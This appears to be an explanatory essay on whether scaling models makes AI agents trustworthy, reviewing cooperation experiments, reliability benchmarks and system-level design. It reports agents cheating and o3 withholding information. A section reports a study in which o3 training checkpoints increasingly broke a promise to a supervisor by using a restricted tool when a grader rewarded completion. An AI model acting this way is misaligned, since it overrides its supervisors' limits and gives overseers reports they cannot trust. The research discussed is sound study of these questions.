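The honest and dishonest DeepMind agents ran on the same model, so model size or skill cannot explain why only some of them cheated. Many researchers go further and argue that scaling up the model does not by itself produce trustworthy agents. The strength of that claim depends on what "scaling" includes.

### Three meanings of "scaling is not enough"

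In the narrowest sense, scaling means adding parameters while keeping the data and training the same. Hardly anyone thinks this would be enough to make agents trustworthy. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, point out that language models get worse at some tasks as they grow, an effect called inverse scaling.

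Scaling can also mean any rise in general capability, whether from size, data or better training. Anthropic writes that coordination does not naturally emerge from stronger intelligence. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) reach the same conclusion from experiments on sharing information. Defenders of the opposite view are harder to find. Rabanser and colleagues reply to it, as does Gu, but neither names anyone who holds it. Yan came close in a 2025 forecast about collaboration, which he has since revised.

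In the widest sense, scaling covers every improvement to one model in isolation, including training it to be honest and helpful. Gu counts data and post-training (the later training that turns a predictor of text into an assistant) as model scaling, so he denies that even scaling in this sense is enough. Anthropic agrees and adds that good behaviour in individual agents does not guarantee coordination. Noam Brown prefers learned cooperation, which is compatible with this claim because OpenAI trains the models that learn it among other agents rather than in isolation.

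Suppose a developer retrained a model to keep its promises, without making it larger, and its agents then dealt honestly with strangers. That would suggest that training matters more than size, but it would also count against the claim that no improvement to a single model is enough to make agents trustworthy.

### The argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Trustworthy conduct requires suitable dispositions and suitable rules between agents, as well as ability.
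2. Scaling raises ability but does not by itself supply the other two.
3. Scaling alone is therefore not enough.

A disposition is a tendency to act one way when others are possible. The furniture shop's agent needs the ability to work out that the café's chairs are for indoor use, and an honest disposition to admit it when a lie would make the sale. Rules determine whether the agent's statement counts as a promise and what the shop owes if it is false.

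The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but premise 2 is ambiguous. It could mean that scaling does not guarantee good dispositions and rules, which a single counterexample would prove. It could also mean that scaling does not even tend to improve them, which requires evidence about trends. The first claim is almost certainly true, but it is of limited use to a developer, who wants to know whether the next model is likely to behave better than the last.

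### Could one strong agent do without the others?

Part of premise 1 may become unnecessary if models get strong enough. In Anthropic's hidden-profile tasks, a single agent with all the facts did better than any of the groups. An agent that works alone and already has all the relevant facts doesn't need rules for deciding whether to believe other agents.

This objection works inside a household or a company, where one owner can give all the information to one agent, but not between owners. The café and the shop will not share an agent, because the shop wants to hide the lowest price it would accept. Agents of different owners will deal with each other, and Anthropic thinks these dealings could outnumber those between people. Even an agent that works alone needs suitable dispositions, since its owner relies on its reports.

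Premise 1 goes too far if it means that every task requires all three ingredients. Software that blocks payments above £900 restrains a dishonest agent as well as an honest one, and two agents that always tell the truth may need few rules. More accurately, ability needs some mixture of the other two ingredients, and the mixture depends on the task.

### Do stronger models behave better?

There is good evidence against the ambitious version of premise 2, that progress in models has done nothing for trustworthiness. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was the best of the company's models at detecting a lying scout, pooling facts and reaching truces. Rabanser and colleagues found that the most capable model from each developer followed the rules most closely in simulated customer service.

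The improvement is uneven, though. The Mythos models sometimes locked their rivals out before agreeing to a truce, and Sonnet 5, from a lower tier of Anthropic's range, shared code best.

Yadav and colleagues tried to separate unwillingness from inability. Ten agents running on the same model spend 20 rounds on tasks that each require four pieces of information, mostly held by other agents. A public directory lists which agent has which information. Every agent has instructions to maximise the group's total revenue. Agents lose nothing by asking for or sending information, though the sender gains nothing for itself.

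A simple program that requests everything it needs and sends everything it is asked for completes about 204 tasks. Agents running on OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many, and those running on the weaker o3-mini completed 50%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 79%.

Across the eight models tested, the correlation between general capability and performance was only 0.16. Eight models are too few to rule out a strong relationship in either direction, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8.

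Two variations of the experiment are more informative. When the software answered every request automatically, o3 reached 95% of the maximum, so it could do the work. When the software made all the requests and left the agents to answer them, o3 reached only 15%. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 was withholding information. That is probably part of the explanation, but o3-mini, which had answered 95% of requests in the ordinary version, also did much worse with automatic requests (17% of the maximum) than without them (50%). The automatic requests must have changed how o3-mini behaved, perhaps by overwhelming it, so the results of this variation do not depend on willingness alone.

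A small bonus for each honest reply helped the models that had withheld information. Explicit instructions about when to ask, send and submit roughly doubled the output of models that had struggled with the work. In this environment, better rules made up for some of what the models lacked. All eight models date from 2025 and are well behind current ones.

### Freeloading in public-goods games

Some experiments from 2025 suggested that better reasoning makes models less cooperative. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven agents play 15 rounds of a public-goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put in a common pool. The software multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally. If all seven share one pool and an agent contributes c tokens, its payoff before any rewards or punishments is

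(20 − c) + 1.6 × (total contributions) / 7

An agent gets back only about 0.23 of each token it contributes, so a selfish player contributes nothing. If everyone contributes everything, each receives 32 tokens instead of 20. The agents could also join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other.

The table shows average contributions and how often agents were free riders, which the study defines as giving 5 tokens or fewer.

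| Model | Reasoning model | Average contribution | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | Yes | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 69% |

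The reasoning models clearly contributed less, but reasoning may not be the cause. All of them came from OpenAI, so there may be other similarities in their training. o3-mini contributed more on average at higher reasoning effort, though there were also more free riders at the highest setting. The prompts gave the agents no goal, so an agent that kept its tokens was not disobeying instructions.

Newer models do not show a general shift towards freeloading. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (October 2026) tested the reasoning models Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, and reports that they cooperated about 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% of the time with exploitative ones. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt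 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate.

Cooperation can also be a habit that ignores the circumstances. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, gave six players 40 units each and ten rounds to collect 120 units between them. If they fell short, a catastrophe would destroy everyone's savings with probability p. Paying an equal share leaves a player with 20 units. If nobody pays, each player can expect to keep

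40 × (1 − p)

which is more than 20 when p is below one half. At p = 0.1, paying nothing is worth 36 units. Four of the five models nevertheless paid roughly an equal share at every positive level of risk, and four of the five paid something even when the risk was zero.

Several models could identify which choice had the higher expected payoff, but their contributions hardly changed with the risk. The success of a group of copies of one model is therefore little evidence of how an agent would act among unfamiliar agents. An agent that pays into a fund its owner doesn't need wastes her money, even if it looks generous. Two of the five models ran without reasoning, so this is only a partial check on the 2025 finding.

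The broadest comparison, Affonso's (2026) *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. Their scores for coordination and strategic thinking were fairly similar, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer explained more of the variation than its size, reasoning or generation did. Models with similar strategic skill can evidently have very different dispositions, as we would expect from premise 2.

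Over time, the rate rose from 8.3% to 56.8% for Google's models and fell from 50.3% to 1.5% for OpenAI's. However, the OpenAI figures compare a "Mini" model with a later one from the smaller "Nano" tier. Among the Minis alone, the rate fell to 6.3%.

Affonso also reports that larger models cooperate more than smaller ones of the same generation. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time and its larger models about 70%. But the larger models played only against scripted opponents, with one trial for each combination. The Haiku models also played against other language models, so some of the gap may come from the difference in opponents.

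### A model that learned to please its grader

A more direct way to test premise 2 is to follow one model through its training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capability and included no safety training.

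The researchers wanted to know whether each version would side with the grader or with the people it worked for. A model might suspect a test if its prompt stated the grader's wishes, so they trained two copies of each version on invented documents instead. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

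Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although it could not finish its coding task without the tool. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when its documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. An earlier version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The effect of changing what the grader was described as rewarding thus grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

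A similar pattern appeared across 14 coding evaluations of neutral style choices. The versions increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers, while their preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. All the versions come from the same training run, so a difference in size cannot explain the change. Training that raises capability can therefore make a disposition worse.

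The experiment does not show how the released o3 behaves, because released models also get safety training. It also does not rule out that better training of a single model could solve the problem, though Højmark and colleagues suspect that this will be difficult. A model that is honest because it expects a grader to reward honesty looks the same during training as one that is honest regardless. The two may differ only later, for example when they negotiate with a stranger's agent and nobody is grading them.

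### An experiment that would isolate size

Anthropic's experiments and most of the studies of cooperation compare successive releases. A new release may have more parameters, more data, longer reinforcement learning and different safety training all at once, and developers rarely publish the details. Any of these could explain why Mythos 5 detects liars better than an older model.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of size, with Qwen3 models ranging from 4 to 32 billion parameters. In one game, two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus. The larger the model, the closer its choices were to people's. The other outcomes showed no comparable ordering by size. Of two Qwen releases with 7 billion parameters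 each, one cooperated in 7% of rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and the other in 100%, so other differences between the releases had a large effect at that size.

A proper experiment would start with four models of different sizes, trained on the same data. Researchers would then train four versions of each: one with safety training, one with practice among other agents, one with both and one with neither. All 16 versions would use the same harness and take the same tests, involving problems such as lying scouts, hidden profiles and incompatible orders, once with rules for settling disputes and once without. Each version should work with other models as well as copies of itself.

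The researchers could then fit an equation such as

conduct = a + b × log(size) + c × safety + d × practice + e × rules

where the last three variables are 1 if the ingredient is present and 0 if it is not. The coefficient b estimates what size adds when everything else stays the same. If b were close to zero and the other coefficients were large, the claim about size alone would have strong support. A separate test of each model's ability would show whether size improves conduct only by making the model more capable. The equation should also allow safety training to work better on larger models, which is quite plausible.

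With the two settings for rules, the experiment would have 32 conditions. An 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 60% requires about 390 episodes on each side of a comparison. Twenty-five episodes per condition would give 400 on each side, enough for the main effect of rules, though detecting interactions between the ingredients would take more. The episodes should cover many different situations, since repeating one dispute 25 times shows only how a model handles that dispute. Training the models would account for most of the cost. Researchers would probably have to use fairly small models, so the result might not apply to the largest ones.

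### Does reliability keep pace with capability?

Even a well-disposed agent is less useful to others if it performs inconsistently. The later version of the Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues includes models up to mid-2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and still shows only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, and barely at all on GAIA, whose more open-ended tasks involve browsing the web and handling files.

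Calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with model size, but smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways, so their runs vary more.

Some of the lag in consistency may come from how it is scored, because progress on hard tasks can temporarily lower the score. Suppose a new model raises the success rate p on a hard task from 10% to 50%. The score for consistent outcomes, (2p − 1)², falls from 0.64 to 0, although the model has become more useful. The score returns to 0.64 only when p reaches 90%.

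A model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, so enough capability would eventually bring this kind of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but consider it irrelevant in practice, because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve. Their reply is convincing for work at the limit of what models can do, but less so for everyday jobs such as moving a dental appointment, which do not get harder each year.

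More recent results are mixed. On coding tasks in unfamiliar projects, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit on slightly more runs than GPT-6 Astra (26.6% compared with 23.4%). It also solved more tasks at least once in five runs (47 compared with 36), so it would suit someone who can check several attempts. But GPT-6 Astra was more consistent, solving 15 tasks on all five runs compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), results varied between runs on 18% to 46% of repeated tasks, depending on the model.

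*OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of programming inside a game engine, gives some evidence that more capable models are usually more dependable too. Ranking the models by success on all of five runs gave nearly the same order as ranking them by a single attempt (a rank correlation of 0.90). The two measures are bound to be related, though, since a model must succeed often to succeed five times in a row. Success also fell by about 31 points when the standard changed from one success in five runs to five in five.

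Unfavourable conditions can undo much of a strong model's advantage. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared ordinary tasks with versions that contained added hazards. The five strongest models' scores fell from 92.9% to 46.3%, nearly twice the drop of the five weakest, which lost 24.5 points. But the strongest also started from higher scores, and the weakest would have lost the same proportion if they started at around 49%. Most of the losses were on tasks that a model could no longer solve on any attempt, so the hazards reduced the models' capability more than their consistency.

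Small differences in reliability matter more in long tasks. If one wrong step ruins a task, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task 37% of the time, and at 99.9% per step it will succeed 90% of the time. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.36 between the logarithm of a model's parameter count and its reliability per step, across a range of open models. Size therefore accounted for only about 13% of the variation. The paper adds that every model must eventually fall below any reliability target as tasks get longer. That conclusion assumes agents rarely repair their mistakes, which was true of the agents tested but may not remain true.

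None of these measures detects a bad disposition. An agent that breaks its promise every time is perfectly consistent, and Rabanser and colleagues warn that a reliable agent can still pursue the wrong goals.

### Gu's case for scaling the system

If better models are not enough, developers might do more to improve what surrounds them. Gu calls this system scaling and argues that future progress will depend as much on it as on stronger models. He writes an agent's performance over a long task of length H as

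P_H = Φ(R, M, C, S, O, G)

where R is the model's reasoning, M its memory, C the way the harness selects what the model sees, S the choice of tools and subagents, O the control of the loop, and G the checks and permissions. Model scaling mainly improves R, and system scaling improves the rest.

This is a list of components written as a function. Gu says that Φ has no closed form and that the factors overlap, so it can't be used to calculate how much a better memory would add. To show that the system matters "as much" as the model, he would have to compare the gains from equal spending on each, which he does not attempt. He also limits his claim to models above a certain level of capability but doesn't specify the level. Xian and colleagues similarly distinguish several ways to scale agents, including their number, interactions and resources, without measuring what each contributes.

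The list is still useful because developers can change most of the items on it without changing the model. The SWE-agent result came from such a change. The bonuses and instructions that Yadav and colleagues added are another example, and are more directly relevant to cooperation.

Gu's answer to the view that stronger models will solve these problems themselves works better for some components than for others. In his example of outdated memory, an agent's note gives the location of a piece of code, and then someone reorganises the project. The note is now wrong, but the agent's search still ranks it highly. A stronger model might check that the file exists before relying on the note, and Gu accepts that better reasoning can make up for badly selected context. If the Bitter Lesson holds here, learned methods may eventually replace much of the memory and routing that engineers now design by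 hand.

Permissions, by contrast, depend on people's decisions. If someone lowers a payment limit and the agent has no way to look it up, the agent can't work out the new limit by reasoning, however capable it is. A more capable agent might be better at asking, but someone still has to keep the current limit where the agent can find it, and software outside the model has to enforce it when the agent is wrong.
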